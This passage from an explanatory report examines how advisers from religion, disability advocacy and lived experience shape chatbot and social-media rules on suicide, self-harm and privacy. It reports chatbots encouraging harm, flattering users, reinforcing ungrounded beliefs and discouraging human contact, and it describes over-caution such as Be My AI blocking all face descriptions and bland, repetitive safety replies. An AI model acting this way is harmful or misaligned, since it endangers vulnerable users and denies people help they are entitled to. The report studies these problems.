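|---|---|---|---|
| Only that God speaks to them | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| Answers raise concern | 67 | 18 | 27% |
| Answers do not raise concern | 933 | 2 | 0.2% |

Two advisers with thresholds of about 1% and 17%, as in the earlier example, disagree about whether to act on the opening message. After the questions, both would act on the 67 users whose answers raise concern and leave the other 933 alone. The advisers' values haven't changed, but with better evidence, almost no users remain in the range where those values lead to different decisions.

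The chatbot can ask these questions without deciding whether God exists. In OpenAI's sample answer, the chatbot tells the man who thought aircraft were stealing his thoughts that no aircraft could do this. It can't offer a comparable fact about God, but it doesn't have to affirm the user's claim either. It can ask what the experience means to the user and whether they could discuss it with someone they trust, perhaps in their congregation. If the voice is telling the user to hurt someone or to stop eating, the danger is the same wherever the voice comes from, and the chatbot should treat it as an emergency.

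A user may instead think that God is speaking *through* the chatbot. Under Navon's rule on deception, the chatbot should answer that it is an AI and not God, which it can do truthfully without diagnosing the user. Psychiatrists who want to avoid challenging a delusion might prefer gentler wording, but they would probably still object to a chatbot that played along.

### Doubts about the meetings

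Some critics think the consultations serve Anthropic's reputation. Scientific American raises the charge of "ethics washing", which means borrowing the moral standing of religion to look better. Some Christian guests also wondered at first whether Anthropic, then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of AI, wanted political allies, according to a Washington Post extract in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Can AI be a 'Child of God'?*. Green left convinced that Anthropic's staff were sincere, and said that their blind spots were "exactly why they want us there."

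Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, thinks it may be more useful to judge what companies do, whatever their intentions. There is little evidence available for that judgment. Green recalled that people at his meeting wondered what to do with the information they now had. Anthropic could answer Véliz by publishing which suggestions it accepted and rejected, but it has kept important parts of the discussions confidential. Many participants had to sign agreements not to reveal its unpublished research, according to a New York Times report by Elizabeth Dias, published in The Salt Lake Tribune as *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026).

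Dias also reports that one purpose of the discussions was to learn how to apply human moral wisdom to AI models, and the other was to raise the possibility that the models are conscious. Some participants thought Anthropic seemed quite concerned with protecting Claude. That is a legitimate subject to discuss with theologians, but any time they spent on it left less time to discuss grieving or suicidal users.

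Others object to the choice of traditions. Anthropic held its first summit with Christians only, and the anthropologist Webb Keane argues that treating religion as a "rule book" favours faiths based on scripture, mainly Judaism, Christianity and Islam. Faiths that centre on ritual or relationships may have fewer principles for a company to extract. Anthropic replies that it doesn't want to align Claude with any one tradition, and says it has met people from philosophical and humanist traditions and people with a range of political beliefs. The later guests support part of that reply, but without a full list outsiders can't tell how many secular people or members of small faiths took part.

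OpenAI and Anthropic joined a wider meeting, the "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable, in New York in spring 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* names Hindu, Baha'i, Sikh, Greek Orthodox and Mormon organisations among those present. Its partial list includes no Muslim, Buddhist or humanist group, although the organisers hope that Buddhists will help to shape a shared set of principles. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, called such efforts a distraction at best. Rabbi Diana Gerson, who took part, said a practical difficulty is that "religious communities see priorities differently".

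OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested that ChatGPT should reflect the "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view". Averaging would work no better for religious views than it did for the psychiatrists who disagreed about boundaries. A Pentecostal pastor may want a chatbot to welcome the news that God has spoken to a user, and a humanist may want it to point out that there is no evidence for this. But both might agree that the chatbot should first ask whether the user has slept and what the voice wants them to do.

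## What do disability advocates and people with lived experience count as harm?

Disability advocates and people who have been through a mental health crisis often object to what a company does to the user, whereas clinicians and clergy mostly object to what a chatbot says. They count it as harm when a company watches people, reports them, sends someone to their door, refuses them a service or treats them as fragile. All of these can happen to a user who was never at risk, so advisers with this experience tend to treat false alarms as more harmful. Under the cost-ratio rule for thresholds, a company that accepted their view would need stronger evidence before it acted.

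Three cases from before or just after ChatGPT's release illustrate these objections. In each, an organisation was trying to protect people.

### Samaritans Radar

On 29 October 2014 Samaritans, which runs a British suicide helpline, launched Samaritans Radar, a free app for Twitter. It scanned the public tweets of everyone a subscriber followed. If it found a phrase such as "I hate myself", it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and advice on how to offer support. It did not notify the person who had written the tweet. Samaritans (2014) presented the app as a safety net for calls for help that friends might otherwise miss, and said academic experts had helped to identify the phrases.

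The charity suspended the app after nine days and closed it permanently the following March. Samaritans attributes the suspension to negative feedback, including serious concerns from people in the mental health community who used Twitter. They feared that people would start to censor themselves, and that bullies could sign up as easily as friends. Responsible Data's *Mental health-related alerts from Twitter* quotes a former Samaritans volunteer who asked people to imagine a stalker receiving an alert about "your every 3am mental health crisis tweet".

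The Samaritans answered that the tweets were already public. They were, but a tweet written at three in the morning by someone with forty followers usually reaches almost nobody, and the app drew attention to such tweets. At first only organisations could ask the charity to exclude their tweets. Individuals could soon do so too, but only if they knew about the app and wrote in.

The UK's data protection regulator concluded that Samaritans Radar had risked causing distress and was unlikely to have complied with the law. Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015) reproduces the regulator's letter to the charity. The Samaritans had spent a year developing Radar, but most of the testers were connected to the project and many wanted it to succeed. The regulator also mentioned media reports that only 4% of the alerts were genuine.

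If that figure is right, Radar sent 24 false alarms for every genuine alert. By the cost-ratio rule, this was worthwhile only if missing a cry for help is more than 24 times worse than sending a needless email. Many people who work in suicide prevention would accept that ratio. But the rule works only if correct alerts help. If a woman was suicidal and the email went to her stalker, the alert was accurate and made her less safe. A better list of phrases would not have solved this, because the problem was who received the alerts.

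Nine days was too short a time to show whether the app saved or hurt anyone, and the regulator knew of no complaint that anyone had suffered damage. Still, the episode complicates the criticism that OpenAI's council lacked a suicide-prevention specialist, because the Samaritans, who specialise in suicide prevention, built Radar. In their apology, they said they had learned that they "must consult even more widely".

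OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature avoids the main objections to Radar because users choose who gets the alert and a person reviews each case. OpenAI's alerts to parents avoid fewer of these objections.

### TikTok's protection for disabled users

In 2019 leaked moderation rules showed that TikTok had limited the audience of disabled people to protect them from bullying. Köver and Reuter, in *TikTok curbed reach for people with disabilities*, describe a section of the rules on users "susceptible to harassment or cyberbullying based on their physical or mental condition". Moderators had to mark videos of disabled people as "Risk 4", which made the videos visible only in the country where they were uploaded. A disabled user in Germany could therefore reach at most 5.5 million of TikTok's roughly one billion users.

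TikTok applied a stricter rule to users it considered especially vulnerable, giving facial disfigurement, autism and Down syndrome as examples. Once their videos passed a certain number of views, TikTok stopped recommending them in the main feed. Moderators had about half a minute to decide whether someone in a 15-second video was autistic. TikTok also kept a list of 24 "special users", several of whom were simply fat or openly gay. One was Annika, a 21-year-old who posted videos of herself dancing. She had received hateful comments, but said her new followers had made her stronger.

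Constantin Grosch of the disability organisation AbilityWatch argued that measures against bullying should restrict the bullies and apply equally to all users. TikTok's rule limited a video's audience based only on who appeared in it, even if nobody had posted an unkind comment. The rule may have prevented some abuse, because fewer bullies would have seen the videos. But a company that counted only abusive comments would have recorded the rule as a success and overlooked the audience these users had lost.

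The Guardian's *TikTok admits censoring certain users' videos to stop bullying* (2019) reported that TikTok had admitted the practice. A spokeswoman said that the approach was never meant to be permanent and that TikTok had replaced it. The company did not answer when Köver and Reuter asked whether it had consulted disability organisations about the new rules. Consultation might not have stopped the old rules. A source inside the company said that staff had repeatedly pointed out the problems and that decision-makers in China had dismissed their comments.

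### Blind users and other people's faces

In 2023 Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers, began testing Be My AI, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe photographs. During the tests the system started to obscure faces for privacy reasons. Deccan Herald reported that Jonathan Mosen, a blind tester, was disappointed and felt he should have the same information as a sighted person. By September the app would not describe any photograph that contained a face.

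The privacy concern was real. David Redmond, who works for an Irish sight-loss organisation, wrote that the tool had once given him someone's name without his asking. People in the background of a photograph have not agreed to be named. Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) distinguished identifying a stranger, which raises difficult legal questions, from giving a basic description, which was mostly what blind users wanted so that they could check their own appearance or enjoy family photographs. The block did not make this distinction. The company published the statement on 18 September, and the descriptions returned the next day. It never explained why they returned, so it is unclear how much the protests contributed.

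The current rule follows the same distinction. Be My Eyes' *Using Be My AI* explains that the app describes faces but does not identify people. The exception is Illinois, where lawsuits under a strict biometric data law have cost companies hundreds of millions of dollars. Be My Eyes thinks its descriptions are legal there but blurs faces because of the legal risk. Blind people in Illinois get less information than blind people elsewhere, regardless of what advisers think about harm.

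Disabled people don't always want access to come before privacy. In *For Meta's Smart Glasses, Access Is An Afterthought* (2026), disability-rights advocate Aboulafia discusses an internal memo about adding face recognition to Meta's glasses. Meta had planned to offer the feature first to people attending a conference for the blind. Aboulafia thinks the company was using accessibility to make an intrusive product acceptable. She points out that a small light is the only sign that the glasses are recording, and many blind passers-by can't see it.

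### A survey of people in distress who use chatbots

The best recent evidence on what people with lived experience want from chatbots is a survey published in November, *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026). The researchers surveyed 202 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year. In that time, each had also had suicidal thoughts, self-harmed, received emergency or inpatient care, or had symptoms of or treatment for a diagnosed condition. About half had had suicidal thoughts, and 71% were in therapy or taking psychiatric medication.

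Three quarters said that their conversations were often or very often helpful, and only 3% said they were often harmful. Yet 54.0% had met at least one "harm-facilitating" behaviour, which means that a chatbot had encouraged or normalised something harmful, discouraged them from talking to other people, or reinforced an ungrounded belief. This was more common among people at higher risk:

| Participants | Met at least one harm-facilitating behaviour |
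|---|---|
| No active suicidal thoughts | 44.1% |
| Active suicidal thoughts | 66.7% |
| Psychiatric inpatient stay in the past year (21 people) | 90.5% |

People who used chatbots more often were no more likely to report these behaviours, so the amount of use does not explain the pattern. Chatbots may respond worse to people in severe distress, or those people may raise subjects that chatbots are more likely to handle badly. The survey relied on respondents' memories rather than records of their conversations, so it can't separate these explanations.

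Bland replies, which developers usually treat as a quality problem, looked more like a safety problem in this survey. Generic or repetitive replies were reported by 81% of participants, and their correlation with bad outcomes after a conversation (0.37) was almost as strong as that of sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery (0.39). Both figures are adjusted for distress, suicidal thoughts and amount of use. One participant wrote that ChatGPT often forgets what they have told it, and that they then feel worse. The cause could also run the other way, since someone who felt worse after a conversation may remember the replies as generic. But if bland replies do harm, a company that makes its chatbot more cautious by giving everyone the same paragraph and phone number could add to the harm it wants to prevent.

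The results on referral are broadly similar. Nearly everyone who had received a suggestion to seek professional or crisis support approved of it, but people who received it more often were not detectably more likely to have contacted a professional. Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with about twice the odds of having contacted a trusted person. Neither result proves cause and effect, and the estimate for professional contact is too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit.

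Participants also ranked six possible replies to a user who says they are thinking about killing themselves and partly want to do it. The most popular reply acknowledged the user and then showed standard crisis resources. Participants disagreed about connecting the user to a human immediately, which 22% ranked first and 25% ranked last.

Varadarajan and colleagues then compared the three replies that centred on resources or a handover to a human with the three that kept the chatbot engaged with the user. They subtracted the average rank of the first group from that of the second, so scores could range from +3 (all three resource or handover replies ranked highest) to −3 (all three ranked lowest). People without suicidal thoughts in the past year averaged +1.30, people with them +0.54, and people with at least two markers of high risk +0.07. The people most likely to need a handover therefore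 had the weakest preference for the resource and handover replies. Their score near zero means that, on average, they ranked the two kinds of reply about equally, not that they rejected outside help.

Their reasons for turning to a chatbot help to explain this. The most common reason (62%) was that they did not want to burden or worry anyone, and 21% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One person in the latter group cared for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and had nobody else to look after him if the carer went into hospital. The scales that clinicians use to rank suicide risk have no item for the harm of leaving a dependent person without care.

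### Disabled people's ratings of ableist language

Disabled people's judgements also differ measurably from other people's when they rate ableist language, which demeans disabled people or treats them as lesser. Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, had 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled Americans rate social media comments from 1 to 10, and collected scores from seven AI systems for the same comments. For the 175 comments that the researchers considered ableist, the average toxicity scores were:

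| Rater | Average toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Three moderation classifiers | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Four language models | 5.3 to 6.9 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.0 |
| Disabled people | 7.1 |

Disabled and non-disabled people's ratings differed by about one point, a gap similar to that between doctors who perform a procedure and primary care doctors. The disagreement was larger over comments that sound kind. Disabled people rated a comment calling autism a gift that makes people smart at 9.67, while GPT-4 rated it at 3.80.

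Disabled raters also sometimes saw less ableism in a post than AI models did. One post explained that a common word for people with dwarfism is a slur. Claude scored the post 6.6 for ableism and Llama 6.0, but disabled people gave it 1.33 because it was criticising the slur. A moderation system that relied on the models' scores could have removed posts by the people it was meant to protect.

A more sensitive model can also rate comments as more ableist than disabled people do. In *Disability Across Cultures*, Phutane and Vashistha (2025) tested newer versions of the same four American models on 100 comments. The models gave the ableist comments average ableism scores of 7.6 to 9.3, while disabled people's scores averaged 6.5 in the United States and 7.0 in India.

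The two groups of disabled people had similar averages but often disagreed about particular comments:

| Comment | Ableism score, India | Ableism score, United States |
|---|---|---|
| "It's amazing how positive you are!" | 1.63 | 5.28 |
| Telling someone with ADHD that they are a superhero | 2.40 | 6.89 |
| "Are you sure your partner loves you?" | 8.13 | 0.67 |

Indian participants tended to judge the comments by what the speaker meant, and saw the first two as encouragement. Only three to five people rated each comment, so the exact scores are unreliable, but participants' written explanations show the same contrast. Adding one disabled adviser to a panel would bring in one of these views.

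Models may still be useful for applying a standard that disabled people have set. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) asked disabled participants to compare GPT-4o's notes on ableist language with notes by trained members of the disability community. Participants agreed with both sets equally but preferred the model's, which they found more consistent and accessible. They still valued the emotional depth of the human notes.

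### When heavy chatbot use is an aid

Disabled people seem more likely to dispute "emotional reliance" than any other harm label. The label is meant for attachment that crowds out the rest of a user's life, but a chatbot makes relationships and obligations manageable for some disabled users.

In *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,984 social media posts about autism and ChatGPT. One autistic user, overwhelmed at a public swimming pool, typed a few words asking ChatGPT for help and got it. Others listed everything they had to do and asked it where to begin, or had it soften an angry email to a colleague. Some liked not having to "mask" (suppress autistic traits to fit in). Several of these uses are frequent, emotional and private, so a classifier could easily mistake them for unhealthy attachment.

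The same posts also describe dangers. One user came to depend on ChatGPT for every email and felt that an algorithm was dealing with people through them, which they called the "ultimate masking". Other users warned that ChatGPT tends to say yes to anyone who asks whether they are autistic. Ma and colleagues did not measure how common the benefits or the dangers were, and people with strong feelings about ChatGPT are more likely to post about it.

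Ma and colleagues suggest adding "beneficial friction" to prevent dependence. They worry that users could lose skills and that a temporary support could become a permanent prosthetic, but many people use prosthetics permanently, and that is not usually considered a failure. Adding friction may be right for someone who wants to learn to write difficult emails alone. It is less convincing for someone whose disability makes it hard to start any task, because the chatbot helps them by removing friction.

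The maker of a chatbot, unlike the maker of a prosthetic, can change or withdraw it overnight. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a user who relied on ChatGPT while recovering from childhood trauma and lost that support when an update changed its responses. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT two weeks later. The #keep4o campaign objected to the phrase "unhealthy attachment" and described the model as an accessibility aid. It claimed that 75% of surveyed users had more human connections because of GPT-4o. If so, OpenAI's definition of emotional reliance would not fit most of them.

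However, the campaign's numbers are weak evidence. The *GPT 4o Accessibility Impacts Report* found that 90% of autistic respondents who still used GPT-4o considered it a "cognitive bridge" that helped them process information and deal with others. But the survey recruited people through the campaign's own hashtag and a forum for complaints about ChatGPT, where people who had found the model useless or harmful had little reason to be.

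Some evidence also links reliance with harm. In the November survey, participants who had had suicidal thoughts relied on chatbots more than the others did. AI was the only support used by 16% of all participants, and 70% of that group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Nobody knows whether the chatbot had replaced other support or provided it where there was none. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* cites a several-week randomised trial in which heavy or emotionally expressive use sometimes went with more loneliness and reliance, while other patterns of use brought relief.

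Hours of use are therefore a poor basis for labelling someone dependent. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that similar amounts of use can reflect casual enjoyment, extra reassurance or a central role in managing emotions. A company would learn more by asking users whether they can stop when they want to and whether they see other people more or less than before. It could also examine how its chatbot behaves. In the November survey, reliance was higher among people whose chatbots had acted like a therapist, promised confidentiality or encouraged them to keep talking. The survey can't show that these behaviours cause reliance, but a company could remove the last two without labelling any user dependent.

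### Help that people refuse

The sharpest disagreement with clinicians is over "active rescue", in which emergency services go to someone who may not have agreed to it. Saltz and Leibowicz report that people with lived experience often find it fraught, especially if they belong to minorities at higher risk of police violence. Some avoid helplines because a call might lead to an involuntary stay in a psychiatric hospital. The coalition that asked chatbot companies to avoid "carceral responses" made the same objection.

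Clinicians reply that a person in crisis may refuse help and later be grateful for it. The coalition's own letter partly supports this argument, since it says that most suicidal crises are brief. Respecting a refusal could therefore mean respecting a choice that the person would soon have reversed. Clinicians also have a duty of care and legal rules about when they must act, while a chatbot company has no comparable relationship with its users.

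Little direct evidence seems to exist on how often emergency visits triggered by a chatbot or website save lives, cause injuries, or are later valued by the people visited. No developer appears to have published what happened to users after it contacted the police. Interviews with survivors would help, but they would miss anyone who died because help did not come, and probably many people who no longer trust the services conducting the interviews.

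The case for forced intervention also depends on how accurately anyone can identify the people who would die without it. Robert Litman's estimate implies that if the police visited a hundred people at high risk of suicide, at least 96 of them would have survived the next couple of years without the visit. Someone with a suicide plan for that night is in far more danger than the average person in Litman's estimate, so this is a stronger argument against sending the police to everyone at high risk than against sending them in an emergency.

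Suppose that an intervention does *h* units of harm to everyone who receives it, and *b* units of good to those who really are in crisis. Then:

**intervene if p > h / b**

As before, p is the probability that the person is in crisis. If *b* is 100, and *h* is 5 for a phone call from a friend and 40 for a police visit, the thresholds are 5% for the call and 40% for the visit. The invented classifier from earlier, whose flags were right about 6% of the time, could justify the call but not the visit. Clinicians and people with lived experience might agree on p but disagree about *h*, which people who have been through a forced intervention know firsthand.

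Users could settle part of this disagreement by deciding, while they are well, whom a company should contact in a crisis and whether it may ever call the police. Trusted Contact already lets adults choose whom to contact. A company that followed these instructions would have the user's earlier consent, even if the user objected during the crisis. But the most common reason participants in the November survey gave for confiding in a chatbot was that they did not want to burden anyone, and people who feel that way may never name a contact.

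## What happened when social media companies took expert advice?

Social media companies argued over self-harm, privacy and unwanted police visits years before ChatGPT existed, and their rules have a longer public history than those of AI developers. Researchers can use that history to check whether what companies labeled as harm changed when their advisers changed. Instagram made the biggest change to its self-harm rules while it was still consulting many of the same people as before.

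### Facebook's early focus on the person posting

Facebook has worked with suicide-prevention experts since 2006. Its rules came to ban promoting self-harm but allow people to admit to it. Mosseri (2019), writing as head of Instagram, which Meta owns along with Facebook, explained in *Changes We're Making to Do More to Support and Protect* that experts had said such admissions can help people get support.

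The same reasoning shaped the rule on live video, which Facebook introduced in 2016. According to leaked moderation rules described by Euronews (2017), Facebook would leave up a live broadcast of a suicide attempt while somebody might still help, and remove the footage once help was no longer possible. A policy update quoted by CBS News told moderators, "We don't want to censor or punish people in distress", and credited experts with the advice to let the broadcast continue. Two months before the leak, *Building a Safer Community With New Suicide Prevention Tools* (Callison-Burch, Guadagno and Davis, 2017) had announced tools for helping people in real time during live broadcasts. It cited expert advice that hearing from people who care is one of the best ways to prevent suicide.

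Facebook does not seem to have published how many people were saved by viewers or how many viewers were distressed by the broadcasts. A leaked document shows that reports of self-harm rose from 4,531 in two weeks of summer 2016 to 5,431 in a similar period in 2017. Those figures are weak evidence of the rule's effect, because live video was spreading quickly at the time.

### Why Instagram banned graphic images

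In February 2019 Instagram and Facebook banned graphic images of self-harm even when users posted them to ask for help or describe their recovery. Several narrower changes followed:

| Date | Rule before | Rule after |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Graphic images allowed as an admission of self-harm | Graphic images banned; Instagram stops recommending pictures of healed scars |
| September 2019 | Healed scars visible without a warning | Healed scars behind a sensitivity screen |
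| October 2019 | Ban did not extend to fictional images | Ban covers drawings and memes that show methods or materials |
| August 2021 | Posts that trivialise suicide or depression could be recommended | Such posts allowed, but Instagram tries not to recommend them |

New advisers are a poor explanation for the February ban. Davis (2019), in *Partnering with Experts to Protect People from Self-Harm and Suicide*, names 18 people from ten countries whom the company consulted, and says many of them had helped develop the original policies. Most of the 18 worked for helplines, suicide-prevention charities, online safety groups and universities. Two of the organisations, Save.org and the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, had already helped develop Facebook's suicide-prevention tools. The list also included the British Samaritans, who had built the failed Radar app.

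New evidence doesn't explain the ban well either. Davis cites no new study of graphic images and describes the research on healed scars and sad memes as incomplete and sometimes contradictory. An inquest found that online content had contributed to the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old British girl, but only in 2022, after the ban.

Molly Russell's death best explains the ban, and Davis says so without naming her. The publicity seems to have mattered more than the death itself, since Molly died in 2017, more than a year before the ban. In early 2019 her father said publicly that Instagram had helped to kill her, and the British health secretary suggested that Parliament could ban platforms that failed to remove harmful content. On 4 February, three days before the ban, Kelleher (2019) reported in *Instagram Chief Admits the Company Needs to Do Much More* that Mosseri had conceded Instagram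 was not yet where it needed to be.

The publicity changed what Instagram asked its advisers. The company had mostly asked how to help the person posting, but Mosseri now wanted to give more weight to other people who might see the images. When asked about both groups, the experts advised that graphic images could unintentionally promote self-harm. The same professions can therefore reach a different judgment about what counts as harm when a company asks them about a different group of potential victims.

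The advisers still had some influence over how far the ban went. They unanimously supported letting people admit to self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and Instagram continued to allow this, although banning everything would have been an easier answer to angry politicians. They gave similar advice about sad posts in 2021, according to an update to *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe* (Mosseri, 2020). Meta also credits its consultations with the October 2019 ban on fictional images, but does not say which experts proposed it or why.

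The published figures measure enforcement, not harm. Facebook (2020) reported these for Instagram:

| Quarter | Suicide and self-harm posts acted on | Share found before a user reported them |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2019 | 835,000 | Nearly 78% |
| January to March 2020 | 1.3 million | Nearly 90% |
| April to June 2020 | 275,000 | Nearly 94% |

The number of removals fell by almost four fifths in the last quarter because the pandemic disrupted the review of posts. Changes in that number, including the earlier increase, therefore don't show whether users became safer. The percentages cover only posts that Instagram acted on, so the company could reach 100% while missing most of the harmful images on the site. It published no comparable figures on whether users harmed themselves less, or on how many recovery posts it removed by mistake.

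### Software that looked for suicidal users

Facebook's suicide-detection system had strong support from crisis organisations. In November 2017, Rosen announced in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* that Facebook would extend the system beyond the United States. Rosen wrote that the company had developed its approach to suicide prevention with Save.org, the Lifeline and Forefront Suicide Prevention, and with people who had thought about or attempted suicide. Vibrant, which worked with Facebook to refer users to the Lifeline, described the AI system as part of their collaboration.

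The engineers first worked with experts to list words and phrases associated with suicide. This produced too many false alarms, such as posts by students who said they had so much homework they wanted to kill themselves. The engineers then trained a classifier on posts that friends and relatives had reported, using Facebook reviewers' decisions as the correct answers. The classifier scored words and phrases in a post and also used the comments below it, where "Are you ok?" was a strong sign of trouble. A reviewer looked at each post it flagged, and a specialised team decided whether to ask the police or another emergency service for a "wellness check", a visit to see whether the person was safe.

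*Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prediction*, a 2019 law review article by Marks, notes that Facebook had no medical records and apparently did not train the system on actual suicides, so the classifier may only have learned to predict which posts worried users and reviewers. Crisis experts helped with the original list of phrases, but the reviewers' judgements set the later standard. A Facebook spokeswoman told Marks that the team handling police referrals included people with backgrounds in law enforcement, suicide and rape hotlines, and social services, but she did not explain how the team decided when to call the police.

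By late 2018 the system had led to at least 3,500 wellness checks. Facebook usually didn't know what happened afterwards, because emergency services keep that information confidential. The number of checks therefore doesn't measure how many lives the system saved or how many visits did harm.

Marks, a law professor, groups the risks under safety, privacy and autonomy. He describes three people with mental health problems or reported suicidal thoughts whom American police shot dead, although Facebook's system did not prompt any of those police visits. An earlier case in Ohio did begin with a warning from Facebook. A woman told the police she was not suicidal, but they said they would take her to hospital whether she agreed or not. In Singapore, where Facebook had its regional headquarters, attempted suicide was then a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. Bioethicists add that people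 understand suicide differently across and within cultures, which is a problem for a system that applies one approach almost everywhere.

Marks also points out that a hospital testing a suicide-prediction tool on patients would need approval from an independent ethics board, while Facebook could decide for itself whether to consult its internal one. He recommends independent ethics review and monitoring, and prioritising gentle responses, such as referrals to counselling, over police visits. The Petrie-Flom Center (2018), which studies health law at Harvard, argued that companies should at least disclose which factors their predictions use and what happens after each intervention. Under either proposal, Facebook could have kept its detection system, and the crisis organisations would have had evidence about whether it worked.

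### Why Facebook did not use it in the European Union

Facebook excluded the European Union from the start. Fortune (2017) reported that Rosen attributed this to "sensitivities", which he declined to discuss. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect six months later, gives special protection to health data. In early 2019, Facebook approached Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its main privacy regulator in the EU, with a plan to use the system there and pass users' details to police and voluntary organisations.

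The Data Protection Commission doubted that the plan had a lawful basis and adequate safeguards, according to its *Annual Report 2020* (2021). Facebook argued that the law allowed the processing in the public interest. The main legal doubt was that regulators might consider the technology to be "making a judgement on someone's mental health", as Tara Hopkins, Instagram's head of policy for the region, put it (GDPR.Report, 2020). A suicide-prevention expert would usually see that judgement as the first step towards help, but under privacy law, making it without a proper basis can be a wrong in itself, even if the judgement is correct and nobody acts on it.

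The regulator also told Facebook to consult public health authorities. Newstalk reported that, according to the Irish commissioner, Facebook had not discussed the plan with them. Facebook agreed to do so, but the pandemic slowed the talks. In late 2020, Facebook proposed a narrower version that would only remove content that broke its rules, and the regulator had no significant concerns about it.

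Under the compromise, software in the EU could now hide a post about self-harm, or delete it if the system was very confident, but could not send it to a human reviewer who might offer help. The Independent's *Instagram adds new self-harm tools that can automatically detect dangerous content* reported Hopkins's explanation that a person could review a post only if another user had flagged it. Users who searched for self-harm still saw helplines, but someone whose post was hidden or deleted might have received no personal response.

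Mosseri argued for human review by reporting that the technology had detected more than 80% of the accounts Instagram referred to local organisations and emergency services in the United States between August and October 2020. This is good evidence that few of these users would have been found through reports alone, but not that the referrals helped them.

In April 2022 Instagram began sending detected posts to human reviewers in the UK, after talks with the health department and the data protection regulator. It still could not do so in the EU. The technology and the suicide-prevention advisers were much the same in both places, so the difference was probably due to the regulators, who could make the company wait when an advisory panel could not.

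### The Oversight Board's legal test

Meta's Oversight Board changed who had the final say over individual posts. Clegg (2020) wrote in *Welcoming the Oversight Board* that Facebook had always taken advice from experts but had until then made the final decisions itself. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on whether a post stays up, but it only has to respond to the Board's wider recommendations.

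The Oversight Board's *Get to Know Our Board Members* describes a mix of academics, policymakers and journalists, but law is prominent among their backgrounds. Afia Asantewaa Asare-Kyei is a human rights lawyer. Yoshino and Lemos, two members who have written about what AI companies can learn from the Board, also work in law. Yoshino is a professor of constitutional law, and Lemos is a lawyer who co-wrote Brazil's internet bill of rights.

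The Board borrows a three-part test from international law on freedom of expression. A restriction must follow a clear rule and serve a legitimate aim, such as protecting health. It must also be necessary and proportionate, which the Board breaks down into three questions for Meta:

1. Could Meta achieve the aim without restricting speech?
2. If not, has it chosen the least intrusive restriction that would work?
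3. Does the restriction actually help to achieve the aim?

The Oversight Board's *Eating Disorder Awareness Posts* (2025) shows the test in use. One Instagram user wrote about their own eating disorder to educate others. Another, who identified as a mental health professional, posted a series of images about how to speak considerately to people who look underweight. Meta's software flagged both posts under the policy on suicide, self-injury and eating disorders, and human reviewers decided they broke it. The reviewer of the second post saw only the third image, which advised people not to guess anyone's clothing size. Meta removed that image and barred the user from broadcasting live or posting advertisements for 30 days.

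Both users appealed. New reviewers found nothing wrong with the posts, but a second round of review failed because the images would not load, and Meta upheld the removals. It restored the posts only after the Board selected the cases. The Board accepted that the policy was clear and that protecting health was a legitimate aim, but ruled that removing these posts was neither necessary nor proportionate.

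An eating-disorder specialist would start by asking whether a post might harm a vulnerable reader. The Board asks whether Meta can justify restricting it, so Meta has to defend the removal and the user doesn't have to prove the post is safe. Both approaches would probably have led to the same answer here, since few specialists would want to delete advice against commenting on people's weight. The decision is therefore useful evidence that lawyers frame the problem differently, but weaker evidence that they reach different verdicts.

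The approaches conflict more over posts that a company hides without deleting. Instagram's experts supported letting people post sad content while making it harder to find. The Board considers reduced visibility a restriction too. In earlier cases about war footage, it ruled that Meta should not have excluded posts from recommendations when they already had a warning screen and were visible only to adults. It might allow more caution over self-harm, but it would still ask Meta for a justification.

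Instagram would have had trouble justifying its 2019 ban on graphic images under the same test. A sensitivity screen is less intrusive than a ban, and Instagram chose one for images of healed scars. To defend the stricter rule, it would have needed evidence that a screen was not enough for fresh injuries and that the ban reduced self-harm. The counts of removed posts that it published don't show either.

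A legal approach also has limits. The Board asked Meta 14 questions in the eating-disorder cases and received no answers, so it could not establish why the errors had happened. Lawyers can require a company to show that a measure protects health, but they still need doctors and researchers to judge whether it does. According to Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026), Meta had responded to 326 of the Board's recommendations by December 2025. But a response can be a refusal, and the Board says Meta omitted or reframed its requests for data on reviewers' accuracy.

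### Twitter's council

In September 2019, Twitter and Facebook, both of which consulted suicide-prevention groups, changed their self-harm policies in different ways. NDTV reported that Twitter would stop treating content about self-harm as abusive when users reported it, to reduce the stigma around suicide. In the same week, *Tightening Our Policies and Expanding Resources to Prevent Suicide and Self-Harm* (Davis, 2019) announced Facebook's sensitivity screens and stricter rules on eating disorders. The changes were compatible, since Twitter was changing how it labeled such posts while Facebook was limiting who saw them, but they show how differently companies can act on advice from the same field.

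Twitter founded its Trust and Safety Council in 2016. The members were organisations, not individuals, and by late 2022 there were about 100. They worked in groups on online harassment, human and digital rights, child sexual exploitation, and suicide prevention and mental health. Few AI developers' panels have that range. The council included civil liberties groups, which tend to worry about wrongful removals, as well as child-protection and crisis organisations, which tend to worry about missed harm.

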